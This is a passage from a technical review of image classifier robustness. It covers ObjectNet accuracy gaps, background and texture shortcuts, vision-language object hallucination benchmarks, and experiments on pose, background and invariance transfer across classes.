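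The two gains are hard to compare. The networks in the other tests appear to have started from one example per class, whereas ResNet-152 had already trained on over a thousand ImageNet photographs of most shared classes and had less left to learn. The results on all 313 classes, most of them new to the network, are harder to dismiss. Accuracy was 23% with 8 photographs per class, 28% with 16 and only 31% with 64. Because only the last layer was retrained, the experiment shows that the network's existing features separate ObjectNet's classes poorly, but it can't show whether rotation, background or something else is responsible.

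### Scores in 2025 and 2026

For the best recent networks, the gap is below 10 points. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared a range of networks by linear evaluation, training the final layer on ImageNet. Their own network, DINOv3, its predecessor DINOv2 and Franca all learned from images without captions. SigLIP 2 and PEcore, the network introduced in *Perception Encoder* (2025), learned from images with text. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports the highest score, for a network that Meta trained on billions of images and videos from social media.

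| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | 84.8% | 54.5% | 30.3 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 66.4% | 20.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 78.6% | 10.5 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 9.4 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 80.2% | 9.1 |
| Xray | 89.3% | 83.8% | 5.5 |

The ImageNet scores differ by at most 5 points, but the ObjectNet scores differ by up to 30. DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by 1.1 points on ImageNet and by 12.6 on ObjectNet, so a network's ImageNet score is now a poor predictor of its ObjectNet score. The ImageNet column covers all 1,000 classes, so the gaps between the two scores are not quite comparable with the 2019 gap. The classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet are slightly harder than the ImageNet average, so the gap on those classes alone would probably be a little smaller.

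The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy disappears in zero-shot classification, where a model trained on captioned images compares a photograph with the name of each class and picks the best match, without further training. *Perception Encoder* reports zero-shot accuracy of 85.4% for PEcore on ImageNet and 88.2% on ObjectNet. The usual ObjectNet test includes only the 113 classes shared with ImageNet, so the model chooses from far fewer names than ImageNet's 1,000, and the higher score does not mean that turned objects are easier to classify. With all 313 ObjectNet classes, accuracy fell to 79.0%.

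PEcore scores 80.2% in linear evaluation, 8 points below its zero-shot score on the same 113 classes. The final layer may have learned patterns in ImageNet's photographs, and it also has more possible labels.

Much of the improvement came before 2025. LiT-22B, a Google model from 2023, scored 87.6% zero-shot on the shared classes. PEcore's image network has 1.9 billion parameters, less than a tenth of LiT-22B's 21.7 billion.

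The gains came mostly from scale and from changes in training. PEcore trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, over 4,000 times as many as ImageNet's training set contains. Experiments in *Perception Encoder* separate some of the other contributions:

- Stronger data augmentation, with heavy cropping, mirror images and changes in brightness and colour, added 2.4 points on ObjectNet but only 0.7 on the average of several robustness tests.
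- Further training on 22 million captioned videos added about 1.2 points. Videos often show an object from changing angles, which may be why they helped, but the experiment did not test this.
- The largest version scored 16.3 points higher on ObjectNet than the smallest, and 7 points higher on ImageNet. It also received more detailed images, so size may not account for the whole difference.

Captions do not seem to be essential, since DINOv3, which was trained without them, came within about a point of PEcore. Siméoni and colleagues attribute its improvement over DINOv2 to a larger network of seven billion parameters and to more and better-selected images.

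These papers give overall ObjectNet scores but do not break them down by room, viewpoint or rotation. A network could have improved because it handles rotation better, or because it was trained on many more phone photographs of ordinary homes. Training collections of this size might also include some of ObjectNet's own pictures, which have been online for years.

Some networks trained on images and text fall well short of these scores. *Xray-Visual Models* also compares Xray with seven embedding models, which turn images and text into lists of numbers that a program can compare. These seven are built on vision-language models and have roughly one to three billion parameters. Without training on the benchmark, they scored between 37.1% and 71.3% on ObjectNet, while Xray scored 79.4% under the same condition.

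## How classifiers come to rely on the background

ObjectNet's published scores do not show how much a change of room lowers a classifier's accuracy. Other researchers have measured the effect of the background more directly, mostly by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them into different scenes.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that any correlation between images and labels can improve a network's score if it also holds in the test photographs. Training rewards the use of any such correlation, whether it involves the object or the background.

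Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. One photograph shows a blurred animal on sand. The animal's visible features are four times as likely in a picture of a cow as in a picture of a camel. By Bayes' rule, the odds of cow to camel are the starting odds multiplied by the weight of each piece of evidence:

odds = 1/1 (equal numbers) × 4/1 (animal) × 5/95 (sand) = 4/19

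The probability of a cow is therefore 4/23, or about 17%. On grass, the same features would give odds of 76 to 1, or a probability of about 99%.

Multiplying the evidence like this assumes that the animal's features and the ground are independent once the species is known. If sand also hides the hooves or tints the coat, the two pieces of evidence overlap, and multiplying them counts the overlap twice.

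Suppose half the photographs in a collection show camels and half show another species, with 95% of the camels on desert and 95% of the other animals elsewhere. Suppose also that the animal's features always favour one species by 4 to 1, and so point to the right one in 80% of photographs. The ground always outweighs them, at 19 to 1, so the most accurate classifier goes by the ground alone and is right 95% of the time. On a desert farm with equal numbers of both animals, it would call every animal a camel and be right only half the time, while a classifier that ignored the ground would still score 80%. The ground-based classifier fails there because the 95% figures don't hold on the farm, not because Bayes' rule is wrong.

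Once a network has learned to use the background, training also pushes it less strongly to use the object. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the correction after each photograph is proportional to the probability that the network gave to the wrong label. This probability is 0.5 for a network that has learned nothing. A network that uses only the ground gives the wrong label a probability of 0.05 in 95% of photographs and 0.95 in the rest, for an average of 0.095. Training therefore pushes it towards the animal's features only about a fifth as strongly.

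### Animals photographed in new places

Wildlife cameras provide a natural test of whether classifiers rely on the background, because each camera stays in one place and its background hardly changes. Terra Incognita, a collection that Sara Beery and colleagues released in 2018, contains photographs from twenty camera traps, which take a picture automatically when an animal passes, so no photographer chooses the angle. The systems the team tested did very well on new photographs from the cameras used in training, but poorly on photographs from other locations. Performance fell more for identifying the species than for detecting that an animal was there.

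The background is probably not the only cause. *WildIng* (2026), which still uses the collection to test classifiers in new regions, lists difficulties such as poor light at night, motion blur and animals half hidden by plants, which can also vary from camera to camera. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) note that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region, partly because some species there were absent from training. They proposed using a general animal detector first, then training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled photographs from the new region.

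### Separating objects from backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 to isolate the effect of the background. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test photographs each. A program called GrabCut traced the object in each photograph, and the researchers removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. They then pasted the objects onto other backgrounds to make new versions of the test set. In the version called Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another photograph of the same class, so a bird still has a bird's usual surroundings. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a random class and gives no information about the label.

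Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images have the same rough edges and traces of the old background. Subtracting Mixed-Rand accuracy from Mixed-Same accuracy therefore removes most of the effect of pasting and leaves the effect of a misleading background. The table shows this gap for ResNet-50 trained in two ways, and for a network from *LeVLJEPA* (2026) that was trained on captioned images and then had a final layer trained on unaltered ImageNet-9 photographs.

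| Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on all of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 |

The first row shows why Mixed-Rand should be compared with Mixed-Same rather than with the original photographs. ResNet-50 lost 19.9 points between the originals and Mixed-Rand, but it lost 13.9 of those on Mixed-Same, where the background still suited the object. That leaves a gap of 6 points between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Across all the networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, this gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes alone, a difference they could not explain. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more photographs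 of the same classes barely changed it. More accurate networks generally had smaller gaps, but they were also better at guessing the class from the background alone.

Networks trained on photographs with the object covered or replaced were right 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the size of the covered area, which gives a rough indication of the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black, with no backgrounds to learn from, still scored about 23% on such pictures.

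Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background caused the network to predict the background's class instead of the object's. Like the results of the searches for failing poses, this figure is a worst case rather than a typical failure rate. However, some backgrounds misled the network on many objects. The most effective insect background caused it to classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

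Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, used a stricter test that assigns each kind of object one kind of background. Li used twenty classifiers to find the hardest pairing of eight objects with eight backgrounds, then tested it on other classifiers and new photographs. Of these other classifiers, Li kept only the 14 whose accuracy barely changed when objects were pasted back into their own scenes. Their accuracy averaged 50.3% over random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. Most of the drop came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. In the twenty classifiers used to find the pairing, buildings lowered accuracy on airplanes by 51 points compared with plain grey, while clouds lowered it by 4. No background lowered accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. The harm therefore carries over to other classifiers, but it depends heavily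 on the object.

These tests treat a background as either suitable or unsuitable. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied the degree of mismatch. They placed cut-out objects on 1,137 backgrounds and ranked each pair by how differently ten trained classifiers represent the object's class and the background's original class. Accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew, by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the farthest, in all 35 models. These included CLIP, so training on captions does not remove the effect. However, some backgrounds, more often human-made settings than natural ones, gave higher accuracy with less related objects.

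The result could be partly circular because the distances come from classifiers. Distances from several independently trained image networks produced the same decline, but distances based on word meanings or on WordNet did not. The decline apparently depends on how alike two classes look to a classifier, which may not match how related they are in meaning.

Bersch and colleagues also examined the internal workings of a vision transformer to find the cause. In some wrong answers, many image patches still indicated the correct object, but the network did not combine them into the right answer. Re-ranking its answers using the patches recovered up to 5.7 points on the images they had analysed. But in most of the extra errors at larger distances, few patches indicated the object.

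Training can make a classifier rely less on the background. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand pictures, its accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose by 17.3 points, and its accuracy when shown only backgrounds fell to little better than chance. Its accuracy also fell on the original photographs, where the background does help. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates this approach, using a detector to separate objects from their scenes, a generator to fill the holes, and a program to recombine the parts into new training images.

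### Texture as a shortcut within the object

Classifiers can also rely on shortcuts in the object itself, such as its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

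Like the grass behind cows, texture is enough to do well on the training task. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the correct ImageNet label in its top five predictions 70% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones raised it to 76.7%.

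Later work has weakened the conclusion that these networks mainly use texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues observed that the borrowed pattern fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more area than the shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the pattern from the background alone made networks choose the shape more often.

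The score is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how much a network recognises. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, which gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. With all 1,000 labels allowed, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet identified the shape in 4% of Geirhos and colleagues' pictures and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither.

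Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% after the shuffling. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%, so the weakness does not come from the architecture alone. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. But the two tests do not compare the cues fairly, because by their own measurements smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling destroyed over 80% of the shape.

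*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks still usually classified by texture in a newer set of pictures where shape and texture conflict, and that training with language shifted them towards shape. Its test has the same basic design as the 2018 one, so some of the same objections may apply. The 2018 result holds for older convolutional networks on the pictures used in that test, but it does not establish how much a newer model uses texture in ordinary photographs.

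### When using context is a mistake

Context is real evidence of what an object is, and people use it too. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a person may need the background when an object is blurred or distorted. In the cow example, a classifier that ignored the ground would be 15 points less accurate in ordinary conditions. Bersch and colleagues found a similar drop in practice, of about 12 to 16 points, when they replaced the natural background with black, white or noise.

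Relying on the background becomes a fault when it overrides a plainly visible object. A poor view of a cow might favour "cow" by 4 to 1, while a clear view might favour it by 1,000 to 1. Even on sand, which favours "camel" by 19 to 1, the clear view would leave odds of 1,000/19, or about 53 to 1, for a cow. A classifier that still labels the animal a camel has given either too little weight to the animal or too much to the sand. It can easily give the sand too much weight if its training photographs show no cows on sand, because it then has no examples from which to learn how strong that evidence should be.

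Whether context helps can also depend on the model. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, a 2026 paper, the vision-language model LLaVA named 62% of objects correctly in their full scenes and 71% with the background masked. Another model, InternVL, did better with the background visible.

### Unexpected objects and missing ones

When a scene is misleading, a vision-language model can miss an object that is present but unexpected, or report one that is expected but absent. *ORIC* (Li, Ling et al., 2025) tested for both mistakes with yes-or-no questions. Its pilot took 50 questions about photographs and changed only the object each asked about. For a baseball field, "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?", and the correct answer was "yes" both times. Four models, including GPT-5, had F1 scores between 96 and 100 on the original questions and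 about 60 on the new ones. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and guessing would give about 50. Image quality cannot explain the drop, because the photographs were the same, but the new objects may also have been smaller or less prominent.

The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about COCO photographs. To find unexpected objects, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph, asked whether a smaller one was likely to be there too, and kept those for which it answered "no". To find absent but plausible objects, they used CLIP to pick those that best matched a similar photograph. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 79.6 and GPT-5 scored 78.6. GPT-5 missed 29% of the objects that were present and falsely reported 11% of those that were absent. Since GPT-5's answers helped select the questions, the test may be harder for it than for other models.

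Object size does not fully explain the misses. GPT-5 found 84% of large objects in this benchmark, compared with 94% in POPE, an older benchmark without deliberately unexpected objects. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL on 600 similar questions raised its score to 82.8, mostly by reducing false alarms. The share of unexpected objects it found rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) built *SpurLens* to find misleading cues automatically. For each object, GPT-4 lists things that often appear with it, such as a road with a fire hydrant. A detector then ranks photographs by how clearly each cue is present, and the program compares a model's answers on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked ones. It reports the cue with the largest difference. On COCO photographs, the averages across object classes were:

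| Model | Object found, with cue | Object found, without cue | False report, with cue | False report, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Choosing the largest difference for each object exaggerates the gaps, much as ranking rooms did for ObjectNet. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, the results of a model that finds 92% of objects would differ by about 4 points between two sets of 100 photographs by chance. The largest of 20 unrelated differences would average about 7 points, a large part of Qwen3.5's 10.5-point gap. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with random rankings and found evidence of real effects, but the published gaps still include the exaggeration from choosing the largest difference.

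They also removed the parts of the image that showed the object before the model processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the missing object in 35% of COCO pictures with the cue and 15% of those without it. The hole may have revealed the object's outline, but that would not explain the difference between the two rates. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) describes a similar error, in which models report that an essential part of an object is visible when it is missing from the picture.

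Instructions in the prompt helped little. Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the picture first reduced false reports when a cue was present from 9.5% to 4.0%, but also reduced recognition without a cue from 91.9% to 82.3%. The model had mostly become less likely to answer "yes". Even naming the strongest cue in the prompt did not remove the gap.

The bias may start in the vision encoder, the part that turns the image into features for the language model. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on an encoder's output and found a gap of about 6 points, similar to that of the full Qwen2-VL model. But the language model can also cause errors. *NoLan* (2026) examined cases in which LLaVA-1.5 reported absent objects and found that its encoder's features usually contained the correct answer, which the language model had failed to use.

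## Changing one factor at a time, and whether robustness carries over to other classes

The studies of pose and of background used different objects and networks, so their results do not show which factor causes more errors. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, compared five factors on the same objects. They also tested whether training a network on some classes in many poses helps it recognise other classes in unusual poses.

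### Five factors on the same objects

The researchers took 50 three-dimensional models for each of 54 classes from an online library and placed them in front of photographs. They changed pose, size, position and lighting colour in 101 even steps each, and used 25 backgrounds showing sky, water, cities, homes or grass. Each of these five factors had a standard value, such as upright for pose. Of the roughly 7 million pictures, about 1.1 million vary a single factor, 3.1 million vary two and 2.7 million vary all five.

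They took eleven networks that other groups had already trained, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They trained each one to name the 54 classes from canonical pictures, once by linear evaluation and once by fine-tuning, then tested it on objects it had not seen. The table gives averages over the eleven networks. Each accuracy figure is the canonical accuracy minus the gap.

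| Factor changed | Gap, linear evaluation | Accuracy, linear evaluation | Gap, fine-tuned | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 82.7% |
| Pose | 42.0 | 30.2% | 50.0 | 32.7% |
| Background | 26.2 | 46.1% | 22.1 | 60.6% |
| Size | 22.7 | 49.6% | 20.2 | 62.5% |
| Position | 5.8 | 66.5% | 6.4 | 76.4% |
| Lighting colour | 2.1 | 70.2% | 3.2 | 79.5% |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that data augmentation explains this order. A program can imitate a shift in position by moving the pixels and coloured light by tinting them, so networks often train on both. It cannot imitate an object turning in depth, because a photograph does not show the object's far side. They put size and background in the same group as pose, although a program can change both in two dimensions once it has cut out the object, as Xiao and colleagues did for backgrounds.

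The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not test it, because the researchers did not train the same network with and without each kind of augmentation. The order also depends on how much they changed each factor. Rotation and tint have no common unit, and a stronger tint would have reduced accuracy further. Lighting can also change in brightness and direction, not just colour.

Architecture made little difference, and the amount of earlier training data mattered more. Four of the architectures came in two versions, one trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and one on 14 million. In three of the four pairs, the version trained on more data had the smaller average gap, both under linear evaluation and after fine-tuning.

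### What a gap can hide

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes networks less robust, because the average gap over the five factors rose from 19.8 to 20.4 points. But the fine-tuned networks were more accurate for every factor, by about 10 points on average. They would be the better choice for recognising objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, where they were right 61% of the time instead of 46%.

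The small rise in the gap also comes from a single network, MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Under linear evaluation, it correctly identified only 21% of the held-out objects in their canonical setting. It had little accuracy to lose, so its average gap was 7 points. Fine-tuning raised its canonical accuracy to 73% and its gap to 30 points. For the other ten networks, the average gap fell from 21.0 to 19.4 points.

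CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the renders also fell, from 30% on the canonical pictures to 16% on those with a changed pose. This 14-point drop is much smaller than the 42-point one, but CLIP still misclassified 84% of the pictures with a changed pose.

Pose is the only factor for which fine-tuning brought almost no benefit. With MAE excluded, fine-tuning raised accuracy on canonical pictures from 77.4% to 83.7%, but accuracy on turned objects rose only from 32.5% to 33.7%.

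Differences of a few points between individual networks mean little here. Nearly all the canonical scores the paper lists for its later experiments are multiples of 1/54, which suggests that each comes from one picture per class. With 54 pictures and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 54), or about 5 points. Comparisons between factors are more reliable, because all five gaps start from the same canonical score.

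### Varying all objects, some objects or half the classes

Ibrahim and colleagues then added varied pictures to the training set in three ways. First they varied every training object in some of its pictures, which narrowed the gaps for all five factors. But the gaps for pose and size were still large when half of the pictures varied.

Next they varied only some of the objects and left the rest canonical. The table averages the paper's scores for the eleven fine-tuned networks, again tested on new objects. The first two columns of scores come from networks trained with turned objects, and the last from networks trained with shifted ones.

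| Training objects that varied | Accuracy on turned objects | Accuracy on upright objects | Accuracy on shifted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 82.7% | 76.4% |
| 5% | 35.5% | 86.2% | 45.3% |
| 25% | 57.5% | 82.7% | 67.7% |
| 50% | 63.8% | 81.1% | 73.7% |
| 95% | 68.7% | 72.8% | 79.7% |

Accuracy on new turned objects was more than twice as high when nearly all the training objects were shown turned as when none were. Accuracy on upright objects fell by about 10 points, probably because upright pictures had become a small part of the training set. The gap in accuracy between upright and turned objects shrank from 50 points to 4, but about 10 points of that change came from the drop on upright objects.

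Training on shifted objects at first made the networks worse at recognising them. The networks already recognised most shifted objects, but their accuracy fell by 31 points after training in which 5% of objects shifted. Coloured lighting had the same effect. Ibrahim and colleagues call this overfitting. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the networks learned to compare a shifted object only with the few objects they had seen shifted. With 50 objects per class, 5% is two or three, too few to represent all chairs, for example. For pose, accuracy started so low that even two or three examples per class improved it slightly.

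In the third experiment, the researchers varied half of the objects in a randomly chosen half of the classes. The fine-tuned networks did worse on the classes that had stayed canonical than on the varied ones, by an average of 60 points for pose and between 46 and 50 points for each of the other factors.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that the overall average of 50 points is more than double the gap without any variation. The two figures are not really comparable, because the first compares two groups of classes and the second compares two sets of pictures of the same objects. Still, varying the lighting for some classes did harm accuracy on the others. Even if the networks had been right on every recoloured picture from the varied classes, a difference of 50 points would leave them right on only about 50% for the other classes, while networks trained without any coloured lighting scored 79.5%.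 For pose, the same calculation gives a maximum of 40%, which is above the original 32.7%, so it can't show whether the canonical classes gained or lost.

The harm is probably caused by a shortcut. If only chairs and cups appear turned in the training set, a network can make fewer training errors by learning that every turned object is a chair or a cup. This rule then makes the network less likely to label a turned lamp as a lamp.

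Only classes very similar to a varied class did noticeably better. Most of the others did about equally badly, and the least similar did worst. But the researchers measured similarity by how people use the class names in text, which is only a rough guide to how alike the objects look. Bersch and colleagues had found that word meanings poorly predicted the harm from mismatched backgrounds, so a visual measure might show robustness spreading more gradually from class to class.

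### New pairings of familiar classes and views

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) reported a more encouraging result in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. They arranged images in a grid with classes as rows and viewpoints as columns, reserved one cell in each row and column for testing, and trained networks on some of the remaining cells. A network might see a Ford only from the front and a Mitsubishi only from the side, and then have to recognise the Ford from the side. One set of images showed toy vehicles from six classes on a turntable, and another showed five car models in rendered streets.

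The researchers kept the number of training pictures fixed, so a network that saw more pairings of class and viewpoint saw fewer pictures of each. Training on more pairings substantially improved results on unseen pairings and somewhat worsened results on familiar ones. The networks had to name both the class and the viewpoint, and the published scores combine the two tasks.

To rule out the possibility that more pairings helped only by bringing the training views closer to the test views, Madan and colleagues added the closest views first and the more distant ones later. The results still improved. More pairings also helped networks trained on views between the front and side of a car to recognise cars seen between the side and back.

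Two differences may explain why the benefit of varied views carried over between classes here but not in the half-the-classes experiment. First, every viewpoint appeared with the same number of classes, so the unusual views were not confined to one group of classes, and each added pairing of class and viewpoint made the viewpoint a weaker clue to the class. Second, the five car models look alike, so features learned from the side of one car are useful for another. However, the rendered views covered only a quarter-turn around the car and up to 50 degrees of elevation, so none showed a car on its roof.

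Madan and colleagues also examined individual units in the last convolutional layer. To help with an unseen pairing, a unit should respond to one class much more than to others, and should do so from every viewpoint. They measured these two properties as selectivity S and invariance I:

S = (a − b) / (a + b)

I = 1 − (highest − lowest)

Here a is the unit's average response to its preferred class and b its average response to the other classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Highest" and "lowest" are its responses to the preferred class from the best and worst viewpoints. The specialisation score is √(S × I).

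Suppose a unit's response to the Ford ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 and averages 0.8, while its average response to other cars is 0.2. Then S is 0.6, I is 0.8 and the score is 0.69. A unit that responds with 1 to the front of the Ford and 0 to everything else has perfect selectivity but no invariance, so its score is 0 and it would be useless for recognising the Ford from the side.

Specialisation scores rose with the number of pairings, as did accuracy on unseen ones. Both were also higher when the researchers used one network for the class and another for the viewpoint instead of a shared network. The separate networks still did better with an eighth as many units, so their size does not explain the difference. These correlations don't prove that specialised units cause the better results.

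*PUG* (2023) describes a similar test with held-out backgrounds. It introduces several sets of images made with a video-game engine, including PUG: ImageNet for testing ImageNet classifiers. Another set, PUG: Animals, has 215,040 images, one for each combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera directions. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds correctly classified 80% of the images with the other 14. Accuracy was much lower when it trained on only 30.

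The researchers then showed some of the animals on every background during training, and accuracy on the remaining combinations fell. The shortcut explanation predicts this, because if a restaurant appears with only ten animals in training, that background is strong evidence for one of those ten.

Texture gave the opposite result. Showing at least ten animals in every texture, such as grass or asphalt, made the network better at recognising the other animals. A texture covers the animal, so the network may have needed these examples to learn to rely on shape, and this benefit may have outweighed the shortcut. Training on medium-sized animals carried over well to small and large ones, but training on small animals carried over less well. Each animal is a single 3D model, so the network never had to recognise a new individual in these tests.

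### Discarding a factor or encoding it predictably

A network's features can cope with a nuisance factor by staying the same when the factor changes (invariance) or by changing in a predictable way (equivariance).

Suppose that moving any animal from a village square to a restaurant adds the same list of numbers, d, to the features a network computes for it. A researcher could measure d on a few animals, then subtract it from the features of any other animal in the restaurant to recover what the network would have computed in the village square. A correction learned from some classes would then work for all of them, even though the network has not discarded the background.

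*PUG* measures how close real models come to this. The researchers change the background behind two animals in the same way and record how each animal's features move. If v₁ and v₂ are the two movements, their similarity is

v₁ · v₂ / (|v₁| |v₂|)

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, movements of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Across nine vision-language models, the average was 0.78 for a change of background, 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size. When the researchers changed the same facts in a written caption, the averages were 0.87, 0.81 and 0.71, so the models encode a change of size much more consistently from text than from pictures.

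The high figure for background is partly expected, because the same new scene fills much of the picture whichever animal is in front of it. The low figure for size is ambiguous. The measure doesn't account for how far the features move, so a model would also score near 0 if changes in size moved its features only slightly and in unrelated directions.

A shared movement is less likely for pose, because the change in the picture depends on the object. Tipping a bus over reveals its underside, while tipping a cup reveals its hollow inside. But features could still track each object's pose separately.

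Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, tested this with 31 networks and 125 objects, each rendered in 162 known poses. They took a new picture of an object and ranked the object's renders by how closely their features matched those of the picture. If the features reflect pose, the renders in the nearest poses should come first. A perfect ranking scores 1. A render that is 90 degrees off still gets half credit, so even a poor ranking scores well above 0.

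The average score was 0.91 when the query was another render, but 0.63 when it was a photograph. Among the five best matches, 8% were more than 90 degrees off for renders and 44% for photographs. Some of the photographs showed objects largely hidden behind others. The features therefore contain a lot of pose information, but changes in lighting, camera and visibility easily obscure it.

In 22 of the 31 networks, the ranking of renders was best at a layer a little under halfway through, and the last layer was almost never best. Later layers may discard some pose information in the process of identifying the object. For photographs, later layers usually worked better, which Yeasmin and colleagues think is because those layers are less sensitive to appearance. Larger networks were not reliably better. A 21-million-parameter DINOv3 scored 0.777 on photographs, and a 1.1-billion-parameter DINOv2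 scored 0.771.

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite property, whether features stay similar enough across views to outline the same kind of object. The researchers used labelled photographs from some angles to find objects in photographs from others, and scored the overlap with the true outline from 0 to 1. DINOv3 did best, scoring 0.81 with four reference angles and 0.77 with a single one up to 90 degrees from the other views. Another network, TIPS, fell from 0.67 to 0.46.

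DINOv3 was among the best networks both at tracking pose and at recognising objects across views. The two abilities are compatible because some features can follow the pose while others stay stable. But Yeasmin and colleagues compared each picture only with renders of the same object, so their result does not show whether the features of a bus and a cup change in related ways when both tip over. A correction could carry over between classes only if they do.

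### Missing examples or a missing mechanism

These findings support two explanations. The first is that networks fail on turned objects because they have seen too few of them. Accuracy on turned objects rose from 33% to 69% as more training objects were shown turned, and networks with larger training collections usually had smaller gaps. Madan and colleagues got better results by using more varied pictures, without using more of them. If this explanation is right, the remedy is more varied data.

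The second reading is that ordinary training gives a network no good way to apply what it learns about one class to another. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) illustrates the problem with a child who handles toys from every side but sees heavy furniture in only a few poses. Unless a network could apply what it learned from toys to furniture, it would need pictures of overturned sofas to recognise one.

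The experiment that varied only half the classes is weaker evidence for the second reading than it seems, because variation in its training set was a clue to the class. Even a network able to transfer robustness might have learned to use that clue instead.

*Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence from collections in which a few classes have many images and most have only a few. Changes such as lighting and background affect all classes similarly, so a network could learn about them from the large classes. But the networks were much less invariant to these changes on the small classes, even when the researchers balanced the training data. Results improved when the researchers used a generative model to learn the changes. The collections therefore contained useful information about the changes that ordinary training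 had failed to apply to the small classes.

Designers can build some invariance into a network, but only for changes they can specify in advance. They can write a rule for rotation within the image plane, but not for rotation in depth.

Either reading can explain why recent networks do well on ObjectNet's household objects, because web collections with billions of images probably include chairs and mugs from many angles. The two readings predict different results for rare objects. If variety in the collection as a whole is enough, those networks should also recognise an unusual machine lying on its side. If each class needs its own examples, they should do much worse on the machine than on a chair in the same position, even if they recognise both equally well upright.

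## How ImageNet-X was annotated

Rendered tests isolate the effect of one factor, but only for the objects and settings their designers chose. They do not explain why a classifier gets an ordinary ImageNet photograph wrong. To study those errors, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) created *ImageNet-X* by having people record how each photograph in ImageNet's validation set differs from typical pictures of its class.

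### What hard test sets leave out

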